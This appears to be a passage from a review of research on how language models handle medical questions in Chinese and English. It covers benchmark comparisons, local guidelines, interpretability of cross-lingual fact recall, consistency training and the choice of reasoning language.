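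Liu and Guo (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT, DeepSeek, and Physician-Generated Acupuncture Treatment Protocols*, took 14 cases from an English-language journal, translated them into Chinese and asked GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 for acupuncture treatment plans in each language. Ten physicians of traditional Chinese medicine rated the plans on seven criteria, such as whether the needles go near the site of the pain, without knowing each plan's source. Liu and Guo conclude that DeepSeek did better in Chinese and ChatGPT in English, but this goes further than their results support.

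The averages across Liu and Guo's seven criteria do not match their conclusion. ChatGPT scored 3.32 out of 5 in English and 3.35 in Chinese, and DeepSeek scored 3.42 and 3.40. DeepSeek was slightly ahead in both languages, and in English it led on six of the seven criteria. The conclusion seems to rest mainly on the criterion about needling near the pain, where both models followed the claimed pattern. DeepSeek did better in English on the criterion about nerves and anatomy. Liu and Guo did not correct for the number of pairs they compared. They also date the GPT-5 answers to July 2025, a month before OpenAI released that model, which leaves some doubt about which model wrote them.

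Language had a much stronger effect on questions about guidelines for traditional Chinese medicine. Zhao, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the adherence of large language models to clinical practice guidelines*, wrote 150 questions from ten Chinese guidelines and had experts score the answers from 1 to 5. All eight models did better in Chinese, including the American ones. Claude 4 rose from 3.02 in English to 4.01 in Chinese, a far bigger gain than DeepSeek-V3's, from 4.27 to 4.50. DeepSeek had less room to improve, but the result still goes against the idea that each model does best in its developer's language. Chinese may work better for questions about Chinese herbal prescriptions, since their names and the diagnoses behind them have several competing English translations.

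*Large Language Models in Patient Health Communication for Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease* also found the same ranking in both languages, with DeepSeek-R1 answering questions about heart disease most accurately, ahead of GPT-4o and Gemini. The table compares one US-developed and one Chinese-developed model from each study.

| Subject and measure | US-developed, English | Chinese-developed, English | US-developed, Chinese | Chinese-developed, Chinese |
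|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver cancer: top ratings out of 38 (ChatGPT-4, ERNIE Bot) | 35 | 28 | 22 | 34 |
| Dentistry: accuracy, different questions (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1) | 74.0% | 60.0% | 64.9% | 76.1% |
| Acupuncture: mean rating out of 5 (GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3) | 3.32 | 3.42 | 3.35 | 3.40 |
| Traditional Chinese medicine: mean score out of 5 (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3) | 3.67 | 4.27 | 4.07 | 4.50 |
| Heart disease: mean accuracy out of 6 (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1) | 5.40 | 5.88 | 5.20 | 5.80 |

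Only the top two rows show a clear reversal, and only the liver cancer study used the same questions in both languages. *Large Language Models as a Consulting Hotline for Patients With Breast Cancer* is another exception, since ChatGPT did better than ERNIE Bot on patients' general questions even in Chinese. Choosing a model by the language of the question is reasonable only as a first guess.

### Supplying the local guideline

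Telling a model which country a question is about may not be enough to stop it from giving an American answer to a Chinese question. The radiation oncology researchers told each model to act as a candidate for the Chinese examination and to follow Chinese practice and national guidelines, but GPT-5 still gave many answers that they traced to Western sources. Naming the country can help only if the model knows that country's rule and can recall it. The researchers did not run the questions without the instruction, so how much it helped is unknown.

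A stronger fix is to give the model the rule itself. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, so the model can read the answer instead of recalling it. Zhu and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, adding the five most relevant passages from a collection of dental texts. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose from 48.6% to 54.5% in Chinese and from 41.8% to 48.7% in English. The gains were similar even though the collection held about 16 times as many English passages as Chinese ones. The model still got nearly half the Chinese questions wrong, although a larger model might make better use of the same passages.

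Retrieval can also bring up the wrong country's guideline. A search that matches only the topic could return an American guideline for a question about treatment in China, especially if the collection is mostly in English. The software would need to filter documents by country and, because guidelines change, by date.

Even the right passage helps only if the model understands it, and models may understand evidence less well in some languages. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (da Silva and Eicher, August 2026) tested this by changing only the language of the passage. Five models answered questions about professionally translated news or other articles, and the questions and answers were always in English. On the harder questions, answers scored 0.456 on average when the passage was in English and 0.078 lower when it was in one of 16 other languages, a drop of about 17%.

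The measure probably exaggerates the drop, because it counts the words that a model's answer shares with an English reference answer. A model can copy the right words from an English passage, but it has to translate a passage in another language, and it loses marks for a correct synonym. The drops were largest on questions that require finding something stated outright in the text or reorganising it, where copying would help most. Some of the loss still seems real, since people in a blind comparison preferred the answers based on better-resourced languages in 62% of the cases where they had a preference.

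The result can't be applied directly to Chinese, because none of the 16 languages came from the best-resourced group, to which Chinese belongs. The gap tended to be smaller for languages with more digital text, but not reliably. Portuguese, a well-resourced language that da Silva and Eicher used for comparison, had a gap of 0.061, and Swahili, with far less text, had a smaller one. The loss for Chinese could be small, but that would need to be tested.

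The radiation oncology questions would suit such a test. Researchers could repeat the questions behind the 33 errors they attributed to guidelines, this time with the relevant Chinese guideline in GPT-5's prompt, once in the original Chinese and once in English translation. If it answered correctly with both versions, it had lacked the information. If only the English version helped, it had trouble using the Chinese text. Errors that remained with both versions were probably not about guidelines, as with the seminoma dose.

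### A Chinese speaker outside China

In all of these examinations, the correct answer is the one that applies in China, because the candidates will work there. An ordinary user's location is harder to predict from their language. Someone who writes to a chatbot in Chinese may live in Shanghai, Taipei, Singapore or Toronto, each with its own laws and health service, and a foreign doctor working in Shanghai may write in English.

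A woman from Guangdong who lives in Toronto needs answers for different countries depending on her question. If she asks when a doctor may perform an abortion, she needs Canadian law. If she asks about cancer treatment, she mostly needs the guidelines her hospital follows, since a drug that is standard in China may be unavailable or unfunded in Canada. If she is studying for the Chinese licensing examination, she needs the answer that applies in China.

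Her own risk of disease is harder to estimate. Cancer of the nasopharynx is rare in Canada and much more common in southern China, and people who emigrate from there keep much of the higher risk. The Canadian average would understate her risk, and the average for all of China probably would too, because the disease is concentrated in the south. The best answer depends on where her family comes from, which a model can't infer from her language or address.

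A model that inferred the user's country from the language of the question would serve most people in China well but often mislead Chinese speakers elsewhere. A model that always assumed the United States would mislead both groups. When the answer differs by country, it would be safer to ask where the user is or state which country's rules the answer follows.

The studies in this section can't show how often models make either mistake. The radiation oncology study changed the language but not the country, and the other examinations also had a single country's answer key. Researchers could take questions with known country-specific answers and vary the user's stated location independently of the language, so that a user in Toronto might ask in Chinese and one in Shanghai in English. Leaving the location out of some questions would show which country each model assumes.

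## How a model recalls a fact learned in another language

A model that answers a question correctly in English but wrongly in Chinese has probably learned the fact. If so, the error must arise somewhere between reading the Chinese question and writing the Chinese answer. Researchers have looked for the source of such errors in open-weight models, whose internal calculations anyone can inspect. Their studies mostly used simple facts, such as capitals and currencies, which have short answers with standard translations, and none used medical questions.

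### One question through the layers

Meta's LLaMA2 answered "Toronto" when given the Chinese prompt 加拿大的首都在哪里？答案是： ("Where is Canada's capital? The answer is:"). *Lost in Multilinguality* (Wang, Adel and colleagues, 2025) traced how the model produced this answer.

The model splits this text into tokens and represents each one as a list of several thousand numbers. In this version of LLaMA2, the lists pass through 32 layers, and each layer adjusts the numbers based on the rest of the question. After the last layer, the model converts the list for the question's last token into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A likely token becomes the next piece of the answer.

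A technique called the logit lens applies that final step early. Leaving out a rescaling step, the calculation is:

probabilities at layer *l* = softmax(*W* × *h*ₗ)

Here *h*ₗ is the list of numbers at layer *l*, *W* gives every token in the vocabulary a score based on that list, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The most probable token is the one the model would produce if it stopped at that layer. For the question about Canada, the lens showed the English word "Ottawa" in the middle layers, although the prompt contained no English. By the last layer the answer had become 多伦多 (Toronto).

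Wang and colleagues repeated this with 2,619 facts in 12 languages and found a similar sequence. LLaMA2 first identifies what kind of fact the question is about, such as a capital city. From about layer 12, the correct answer rises in the ranking of likely words, both in English and in the language of the question. From about layer 28, the English word falls while the word in the question's language keeps rising. In the middle layers, the model's internal vectors for a question in English and in another language are also very similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means they point in the same direction). The model therefore seems to retrieve the fact from a representation that the languages partly share, and then convert the answer into the language of the question.

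### Never retrieved, or wrongly expressed

The Toronto answer is a failure of conversion, because the correct city was present and then lost. In other cases the correct answer never appears in the middle layers. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, counted both kinds of failure in Llama-3.2-3B, a small Meta model. Tested on 477 facts in six languages, including Chinese, the model answered 21.3% of prompts correctly. The correct English word had appeared in the middle layers in 21.7% of the errors. Out of every 100 prompts, the model therefore answered about 21 correctly, lost about 17 answers in conversion and never retrieved the other 62.

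Language doesn't account for all of those 62, since they include any facts that the model can't recall in English either. The model had stored some of the missing facts, however. It retrieved noticeably more answers when Lu and colleagues put five solved examples before each question, so part of the problem was that it hadn't identified what the prompt required.

They also tested the conversion stage by intervening in it. They took the average of the model's internal numbers when it translated single words, subtracted their average when it recalled facts, and added the difference to the numbers at layer 21. The share of retrieved answers that came out correctly in the target language rose from 39.6% to 67.7%, with the largest gains in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The added numbers were the same for every question, so they can't have supplied the answers.

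Wang and colleagues, by contrast, identify conversion as the main point of failure. The disagreement is probably smaller than it looks, because they concentrated on questions that the model got right in English and wrong in another language. This leaves out facts the model never learned and makes conversion failures more prominent. They also report average rankings at each layer, not the number of errors of each kind. Their repair does support the importance of the last layers. Replacing these layers with a simple linear formula fitted to correct answers raised LLaMA2's average accuracy from 71.5% to 76.1%.

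Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025) give a higher estimate in *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*. They asked two models to translate 400 words from Spanish, Hindi and Telugu into 36 languages. Failed conversion accounted for 49.6% of Aya-23-8B's failures and 59.4% of Llama-3.1-8B's. But their test for retrieval was generous, since it counted a word as retrieved if a correct equivalent appeared even briefly, in any language other than the source, at any layer before the last. Conversion also failed most often in languages with little training text, such as Marathi, so the share for Chinese is probably lower.

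Checking only the first token of a model's answer can give misleading results in Chinese, because a token may be only part of a word. When asked in Chinese which continent the Vinson Massif is on, a small multilingual model called BLOOM answered 南美洲 (South America) instead of 南极洲 (Antarctica). Both answers start with the same token, so a first-token check would have marked the wrong answer correct.

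### Whether the shared representation is English

The appearance of "Ottawa" while the model processes a Chinese question suggests that it works in English and translates at the end. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) argue for roughly this view. They had four open models write sentences in several languages and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in earlier layers. In Mandarin, it appeared for 41% of words in Aya-23-35B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B and 71% in Gemma-2-27B. It appeared more often for nouns and verbs than for grammatical words.

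Wang and colleagues found that models differ in which languages appear in their middle-to-upper layers. With Chinese input, English words dominated these layers in LLaMA2, which learned mostly from English. BLOOM, whose training text was only 31.3% English, had a mixture of English, French, Spanish, German and other languages. They conclude that a model has its own concept space, which need not match any one language. The two models also differ in size, which weakens the comparison. Their BLOOM has 560 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and their LLaMA2 has 7 billion. But Bafna and colleagues compared two models of similar size and also found a mixture. English made up 48.5% of the correct middle-layer words in Llama-3.1-8B and only 30.7% in the more multilingual Aya-23-8B.

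The logit lens alone cannot show whether an intermediate representation is English or language-neutral. It can only return tokens from the vocabulary, so it would match a neutral representation to the nearest word, which would usually be English in a model trained mostly on English.

Schut and colleagues have better evidence from steering, which means adding numbers that push the model's output towards a topic such as animals. Numbers derived from English sentences generally worked better than those derived from sentences in the output language. If the representation were completely neutral between languages, both should have worked about equally well. The result fits an English-centred representation, although the English numbers might also work better because the model has learned topics more precisely in English.

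On balance, the evidence favours a representation that is shared across languages but biased towards English, and more so when the training text contains more English. None of these studies examined a Chinese-developed model, which could be less biased towards English or biased towards Chinese instead. They also do not establish how models recall facts learned in Chinese, such as the rules on practising medicine in China.

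### Removing facts from the training text

A model that answers a question correctly in Chinese may have learned the fact from a Chinese web page rather than from English text. To tell which, researchers have to control the training text. Oji, Braun and colleagues did this in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (September 2026), with Persian as the target language.

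The researchers started with a model trained only on English text and code, and trained it further on about 60 billion tokens of Persian, with some English mixed in to limit forgetting. For the main experiment, they first deleted every Persian sentence that mentioned the subject of any of their 500 test facts. If Albert Einstein was a subject, the model could have learned only from English where he died. In the test, the model had to rank the correct ending of a Persian sentence above four plausible wrong ones. The table shows how often it succeeded on facts it had got right in English.

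| Training text | Correct in Persian, if correct in English |
|---|---|
| English only | 27.5% |
| English, then Persian without the test subjects | 39.9% |
| English, then all the Persian text | 59.7% |
| English, then Persian with other sentences removed at random | 61.6% |

Transfer from English accounts for only about 12 points of the 39.9% score, since the model with no Persian training scored 27.5%, a little above the 20% expected from guessing. Reading about the subjects in Persian added another 20 points. The last row rules out the smaller quantity of text as the explanation for this difference.

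Facts transferred between languages more often when their subjects were common in the English text. The model scored 46% to 51% on subjects with 100,000 to 10 million English mentions, but on those with fewer than 1,000 it scored little better than it did without Persian training. If Chinese behaves similarly, a model could easily fail to recall a rare disease in Chinese when its training text covers the disease only in English.

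This result may not apply to Chinese medical questions, for two reasons. First, deleting every mention of a subject also deletes the Persian spelling of its name, whereas most diseases and drugs are mentioned somewhere in Chinese text. When the researchers put the names back in uninformative sentences, the score fell to 35.6%, but the repetitive sentences may themselves have lowered it. Second, the model has only 572 million parameters, and nobody has repeated the experiment on a large one. However, Persian and Chinese both use a different script from English, which may make names harder to match.

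### A correct judgement that does not reach the answer

Information can also get lost when the answer needs no translation. *Fair Fact-Checking* (Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues, September 2026) gave eight models 1,500 claims in eight languages and asked whether each was true. The instructions and claims were in the language being tested, but the models had to answer TRUE or FALSE in English.

The researchers scored each claim by how strongly the model preferred TRUE to FALSE. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. They also built a probe, a simple classifier that uses the numbers in one of the model's layers to predict whether a claim is true. They trained it on 750 labelled claims and tested it on the other 750.

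Outside English, the probe averaged 0.910 and the models' own answers averaged 0.823, so the layers held information about the truth that did not reach the answers. English showed a smaller gap, with figures of 0.935 and 0.870. Ahmad and colleagues divide the English lead of 0.046 in the models' answers into two parts. About 0.026 comes from weaker information in the layers outside English, and about 0.021 from the models making less use of that information.

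For Chinese, the average lead of English was larger, at about 0.077:

| Model | English | Chinese | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 0.857 | 0.772 | 0.085 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.834 | 0.659 | 0.175 |
| Gemma-9B | 0.878 | 0.762 | 0.116 |
| Mistral-24B | 0.888 | 0.824 | 0.064 |
| Gemma-27B | 0.860 | 0.790 | 0.070 |
| Qwen-32B | 0.885 | 0.862 | 0.023 |
| DeepSeek-67B | 0.875 | 0.855 | 0.020 |
| Llama-70B | 0.879 | 0.820 | 0.059 |

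The two Chinese-developed models, Qwen and DeepSeek, have by far the smallest gaps. Among the others, the three largest models have smaller gaps than the three smallest.

A probe can find patterns that the model itself never uses. The study describes its claims as a mixture of fact-checked news and encyclopedic facts, but its list of sentence templates covers only encyclopedic facts, and 73% of the claims are about twin cities, shared borders or official languages. With 750 labelled examples, the probe may therefore have learned which pairs of places look plausible.

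The researchers' correction is stronger evidence because it changes the model's own answers. For each language, they calculated a shift and rotation that brought the internal numbers for a claim closer to those for its English version, and applied it at up to three layers. The average outside English rose from 0.823 to 0.859. Matching claims with the wrong English counterparts made the answers much worse, so the improvement depended on the content of the claims. In Chinese, the average rose only from 0.793 to 0.819, closing about a third of the gap with English.

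### From small open models to current ones

Outsiders cannot decode the layers of GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.8, so applying these results to them is an inference. The percentages certainly don't apply. Llama-3.2-3B failed on nearly four-fifths of simple facts, while the recent proprietary models in *HealMed* lost only 2 to 5 points in Chinese on much harder questions. Larger models are probably better at conversion. When Bafna and colleagues repeated part of their test on a 70-billion-parameter Llama, it retrieved about as many words as the 8-billion version but expressed more of them correctly. Many current models also write out their reasoning before answering, which gives them another chance to recover a fact.

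Other models are more likely to share the two points of failure than to fail at each one equally often. Researchers could look for both in a closed model by asking each question twice in Chinese, requesting the answer once in Chinese and once in English. If the English answers were correct more often, conversion into Chinese would be the likely problem. If both answers were wrong but the model was right when the question and answer were both in English, it probably failed to retrieve the fact from the Chinese question.

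### Training a model to give the same answers

Developers can also train a model to give consistent answers across languages. *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-tested method, direct consistency optimization (DCO). DCO needs paired questions with matching candidate answers, but no answer key.

The original model first gives a probability to each candidate in both languages. DCO then combines them into a target. For the Chinese version, assuming a perfect translation, the target is:

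target for an answer ∝ its probability in Chinese × (its probability in English)^β

The exponent β sets how much weight English gets, and the target for the English version is calculated the same way with the two languages swapped. Training then adjusts the model until its probabilities in each language match the targets.

Suppose a model asked for Canada's capital gives Toronto 60% and Ottawa 40% in Chinese, but Ottawa 90% and Toronto 10% in English. With β at 1, multiplying the probabilities across languages gives 0.36 for Ottawa and 0.06 for Toronto, which normalizes to a target of 86% Ottawa in both languages. Training toward this target corrects the Chinese answer. But if the model were 90% sure of Toronto in English and 60% sure of Ottawa in Chinese, the target would be 86% Toronto, and training would spread the error to Chinese.

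The method therefore improves accuracy only if the more confident language is usually right. Liu and colleagues checked this for Qwen2.5-14B and found that its probabilities were much more concentrated on questions it answered correctly. They then applied DCO on academic questions, pairing English with one other language at a time. Qwen2.5-14B's average accuracy outside English rose from 58.1% to 66.6%, and its English accuracy rose by 1.6 points. The other models gained less. Gemma3-12B gained 1.4 points outside English and lost 0.9 points in English.

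The effect partly carried over to medicine. After Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B on only 390 microeconomics questions, its accuracy in languages other than English rose by 3.8 points in anatomy and 7.0 points in medical genetics.

A small trial in Chinese and English also tested a related method, in which the model writes out a solution and earns a reward for consistency. The results include accuracy and the overlap between the questions answered correctly in each language, from which one can calculate how many questions the model got right in both languages or in only one.

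| Before → after training | English | Chinese | Right in both | Right in only one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, academic questions | 66.2% → 70.1% | 58.8% → 59.7% | 51.0% → 54.5% | 23.0% → 20.9% |
| Gemma3-12B, academic questions | 71.9% → 72.4% | 64.8% → 66.7% | 56.7% → 58.1% | 23.3% → 22.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, school mathematics | 89.2% → 90.0% | 83.6% → 86.8% | 79.2% → 82.2% | 14.3% → 12.4% |
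| Gemma3-12B, school mathematics | 90.3% → 92.3% | 87.1% → 88.1% | 82.9% → 85.1% | 11.6% → 10.3% |

Accuracy rose everywhere, but most of the discordant pairs remained. On the academic questions, Qwen's language gap widened from 7.4 to 10.4 points because its accuracy rose more in English than in Chinese.

### Correct or only alike

The usual measure of consistency, RankC, compares how a model ranks the candidate answers in two languages, so a model that prefers the same wrong answer in both gets full credit. *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) therefore counted consistently correct and consistently wrong answers separately, using facts in 12 languages. Training with DCO raised both shares, but the correct share rose more. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share of facts that were correct in all 12 languages rose from 5.3% to 11.8%, and the share that were consistently wrong rose from 1.7%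 to 3.0%. In OLMo-2, a model trained mostly on English, the correct share rose from 1.7% to 6.4% and the wrong share from 1.5% to 4.1%.

Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models*, compared DCO with training that treats the model's English answer as the right one. On academic questions, the English-based training raised Gemma3-4B's consistency by 5.3 points but lowered its accuracy by 3.8 points. DCO raised consistency by 12.1 points and lowered accuracy by 0.4. A developer who measured only consistency would have missed the loss of accuracy in both cases.

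The gains also depend on the form of the question. When von Rad and colleagues removed the answer options, DCO's advantage on Qwen disappeared, and accuracy fell by 0.6 points in the languages used for training. Qi and colleagues likewise found that improvements carried over poorly between tests unless the answers had a similar format. A model that scores better on a licensing examination may therefore be little better at answering a patient's typed question in free text.

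Rewarding correct answers worked better for free-text replies. Von Rad and colleagues gave the model a reward for each correct answer in the 12 languages and a bonus if all were correct. This method requires an answer key. It raised Qwen's accuracy without answer options by 9.4 points in the trained languages. OLMo's accuracy rose from 9.8% to 15.2% in Chinese and from 62.9% to about 74% in English, so the gap between the two languages grew from 53 to about 59 percentage points.

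Consistency across languages is the wrong aim when the correct answer depends on the country, as Liu and colleagues warn. Qi and colleagues tested whether making a model more consistent harms its answers about local customs and facts. Their questions didn't name the country, so the model had to infer it from the language and context. They found no systematic harm on multiple-choice questions, but small losses in free-text answers outside English. Neither test covered medical guidelines or law, and both treated language as a clue to the country, which would mislead a Chinese speaker in Toronto. Developers could reduce the risk by naming the country in both language versions of each training question, since both should then have the same answer.

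## Which language the model reasons in

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and these steps may not be in the user's language. For example, a model may answer a Chinese question in Chinese after reasoning entirely in English. This reasoning is ordinary text, unlike the processing inside the model's layers, so researchers can read it and change its language.

### Separating the question from the reasoning

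A model can reason in Chinese or English about a question in either language, which gives four combinations. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) used all four to study moral judgements, but tests of accuracy usually cover fewer.

When no reasoning language is specified, models differ in which one they use. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Matters* that open-weight models reason mainly in English or Chinese, and that the larger ones mostly used English whatever the language of the question. But in a small check by the *HealMed* team, the medical model HuatuoGPT-o1 reasoned in Chinese for all 15 of its answers to Chinese questions, and in English for the seven Thai answers that showed any reasoning.

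Tam and colleagues controlled the reasoning language by writing the first words of the model's reasoning, such as "Okay" for English, and the model continued in that language. The table shows the average accuracy of four models on 32 subjects from the academic test MMLU.

| Question | Reasoning | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| English | English | 83.0% |
| Chinese | English | 83.1% |
| Chinese | Chinese | 80.2% |
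| English | Chinese | Not reported |

On these averages, reading the question in Chinese didn't lower the models' scores, but reasoning in Chinese lowered them by about three points. On Swahili questions, by contrast, the models scored only 48.8% even when they reasoned in English, so they must often have misread the questions.

Reasoning in Chinese also lowered scores only slightly on 500 mathematics problems that Google Translate had put into Chinese. The same four models averaged 87.7% when reasoning in English and 85.9% in Chinese. English reasoning raised the smallest model's score by 5.2 points but lowered another's by 1.4, a difference of only seven problems that could be chance. On Japanese problems, English reasoning raised the average score by 18.5 points. All four models came from Chinese developers, so reasoning in Chinese may lower scores more in models from elsewhere.

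It isn't clear why English reasoning helps. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* found that Chinese reasoning had only about a quarter as many characters as English reasoning. This is weak evidence that models skip steps in Chinese, because a faithful Chinese translation of an English text is also far shorter in characters.

### Failures of understanding

A model that reasons in English about a question in another language often starts by restating the question in English, and it can get the restatement wrong. One small Qwen model misread a Korean question about a candle that melts by 2 centimetres an hour. It took the rate to be 2 centimetres a minute and calculated that the candle would lose 480 centimetres in four hours instead of 8.

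Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, call this an understanding failure and estimate how much of the gap between languages it explains. They divide the process into understanding the question, reasoning in English, and writing the answer in the original language. They removed understanding failures by placing the test's English version of the question at the start of the reasoning, and removed failures in writing the answer by taking it from the reasoning instead of the final reply. They attributed any remaining gap to the reasoning itself.

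Because the two changes might interact, the researchers measured the effect of each one with and without the other, and averaged the results:

contribution of understanding = ½ × [(*U* − *base*) + (*UT* − *T*)]

Here *base* is the model's unaided accuracy, *U* its accuracy with the English question supplied, *T* its accuracy when the answer is taken from the reasoning, and *UT* its accuracy with both changes. For Alibaba's Qwen3-4B on the easiest mathematics questions in Japanese, *base* was 85.3%, *U* 91.5%, *T* 85.1% and *UT* 91.2%, so understanding failures contribute 6.15 points. The model scored 11.2 points lower in Japanese than in English, so these failures account for 55% of the gap. Reasoning accounts for the other 45%, and writing the answer for none. In Swahili, understanding failures account for 87% of a 67-point gap.

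Kang and colleagues conclude that understanding failures are the main cause of the overall gap. Their calculation gives more weight to languages with larger gaps, so the conclusion depends heavily on Swahili. It may not hold for Chinese, which was not among the ten languages they studied (English, German, Spanish, Arabic, Japanese, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Telugu). Results from Tam and colleagues suggest that it doesn't, at least for the models they tested.

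Even the 55% for Japanese may be too high, because supplying the test's English version removes any faults in the Japanese translation as well as the model's misreadings. When GPT-4.1 translated the Japanese text into English instead, accuracy rose only to 87.5%, compared with 91.5% for the test's own English version. Errors in the Japanese questions may explain some of this difference, although with 125 questions it could partly be chance.

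The researchers also tried translating only the questions the model seemed to have misunderstood. They trained a probe to spot likely misunderstandings from the model's internal numbers at the end of its reasoning. GPT-4.1 then translated the flagged questions, and Qwen3-4B answered them again.

| Qwen3-4B, easiest mathematics questions | No translation | Flagged questions translated | All questions translated | Share flagged |
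|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten languages | 81.1% | 88.0% | 89.4% | 19.3% |
| Swahili | 29.3% | 81.3% | 85.3% | 86.4% |
| Japanese | 85.3% | 86.1% | 87.5% | 13.1% |
| Korean | 90.7% | 91.5% | 92.5% | 5.9% |

Translating about a fifth of the questions gave most of the benefit of translating them all. But Swahili accounted for three-quarters of the average gain, while Japanese and Korean gained less than a point each. OpenAI's larger gpt-oss-20b gained nothing on average from full translation (88.0% without it and 87.9% with it). Translation would probably improve results in Chinese by a point or two at most.

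### Errors that English reasoning introduces

Saji, Dabre and colleagues also found in *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) that models usually answer more accurately when they reason in English. The advantage was larger on expert science questions than on school mathematics, though the science questions were not available in Chinese. The English reasoning contained more checks and changes of approach.

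They are mainly concerned about errors the model makes when it translates the question for itself. In one example, a man has three pen pals and writes two letters a week to each. When QwQ-32B reasoned in English about the Hindi version, it translated this as two letters a week in total and got the wrong answer. It answered correctly when it reasoned in Hindi.

GPT-4o-mini judged whether wrong answers from English reasoning involved a mistranslation or an omission. On school mathematics, 77% of these errors did for languages with little training text, and 30% did for languages with plenty, a group that includes Chinese. At the 30% rate, if a model got ten Chinese questions in a hundred wrong, about three of those errors would involve a translation fault. The 30% does not show how many errors Chinese reasoning would have prevented, because the judge looked only for translation faults and did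 not check whether the model could solve the problem in the original language.

Saji and colleagues and Kang and colleagues describe largely the same weakness, since both find that models misread questions when converting them into English. To address it, Kang and colleagues supply a better translation, while Saji and colleagues want developers to improve reasoning in other languages. Either remedy can help less in Chinese, because models misread fewer Chinese questions and already reason nearly as well in Chinese as in English.

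### Local facts and the effect of script

Mathematics questions require little outside knowledge, but many specialist questions depend on facts that a model may have learned mostly in one language. In *LLMs Are Globally Multilingual Yet Locally Monolingual*, Kang and Kim (2025) tested this with 1,060 factual questions originally written in Chinese. They asked models each question in Chinese and in English, using Google Translate for the English version, with and without an instruction to think in the other language. The models had to answer in the language of the question.

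| Accuracy | Asked in Chinese | Asked in Chinese, told to think in English | Asked in English | Asked in English, told to think in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small | 60.5% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 55.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.9% | 63.7% | 59.1% | 60.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.7% | 57.4% | 52.8% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 71.7% | 70.0% | 61.2% | 64.4% |

All four models did better in Chinese, by 6.5 points on average. When the questions were in English, telling the models to think in Chinese recovered only about a quarter of that gap. The language of the question therefore seems to matter more for these facts than the language of the reasoning. However, none of the four is a reasoning model, so the instruction may have changed little about how they worked. Some of the gap could also come from Google's translations garbling Chinese names and terms. Models don't always do better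 in the original language either, as Mistral and Llama did better on Arabic questions after translation into English.

Matching names across scripts may be a large part of the problem. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, tested five reasoning models on obscure local facts, for example by asking in English about a Serbian monastery. They used regression to separate the effect of script from the model's ability, the fact's source language and how well the model reads the question's language. Asking in the same script as the source language raised the chance of a correct answer by 12.1 percentage points on one test and 13.3 on the other. After accounting for script, they found no significant further benefit from asking in the source language itself or one from the same family.

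The effect persisted even though the models reasoned almost entirely in English. Qwen3 and GLM, both from Chinese developers, sometimes reasoned in Chinese when asked in Chinese.

In another experiment, the researchers wrote the key name in its original script at the start of the English reasoning. This raised accuracy by 2.1 points on questions that crossed scripts and by 0.5 points on the others, compared with a similar opening that left out the name. Linking names across scripts is evidently part of the difficulty, but the gain is too small to explain most of the script effect.

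The study doesn't give a separate figure for Chinese and English, and 12 or 13 points is probably too high an estimate for ordinary medicine. Its questions concern facts that appear in only one or a few languages, whereas common diseases and drugs appear widely in both Chinese and English. The questions were also hard, and on one of the tests even the best model answered under a third correctly. The effect could be larger for herbal medicine, where a model has to connect a romanised name such as "fuzi" with 附子, the name in Chinese texts.

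### One clinical question by two routes

The language a model reasons in could matter in medicine. In an invented example, a patient writes 我有蚕豆病，得了膀胱炎，能吃呋喃妥因吗？ ("I have broad bean disease and a bladder infection. Can I take nitrofurantoin?"). Broad bean disease is an everyday Chinese name for G6PD deficiency, an inherited enzyme shortage that is fairly common in southern China. Nitrofurantoin is a standard antibiotic for bladder infections, but it can destroy red blood cells in people with this condition, so the patient should avoid it and ask a doctor for an alternative.

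If the model reasons in Chinese, it can connect 蚕豆病 directly with Chinese texts about the condition. This leads to the right answer if the model learned the warning about nitrofurantoin in Chinese or can retrieve it from English. Otherwise it may retrieve only the fact that the drug treats bladder infections, and answer yes.

If the model first translates the question into English, the result depends on how it translates the name of the disease. English drug references use "G6PD deficiency" in their warnings, so this translation makes the right answer easier to find. "Broad bean allergy" would not lead to those warnings. The model could then reason correctly about the wrong condition and recommend the drug in fluent Chinese, and the patient would see no sign of the mistake.

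A strong current model would probably answer this question correctly by either route. Translation is more likely to help when the terms have standard English equivalents and the question is hard because of the medicine or a long chain of reasoning. It is more likely to harm when the answer depends on an everyday expression, a local name or a Chinese rule.

*Med-CoReasoner* (Gao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) combined both routes by having a model reason separately in English and in the language of the question. The system listed the medical concepts from each chain, kept the English list as its framework and added the local concepts that resembled something on it. In the example, the system might keep 蚕豆病 alongside a poor English translation, and the Chinese term could then point the model to the real condition. The system would drop a local concept with no English counterpart, which is a weakness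 in a method meant to preserve local knowledge.

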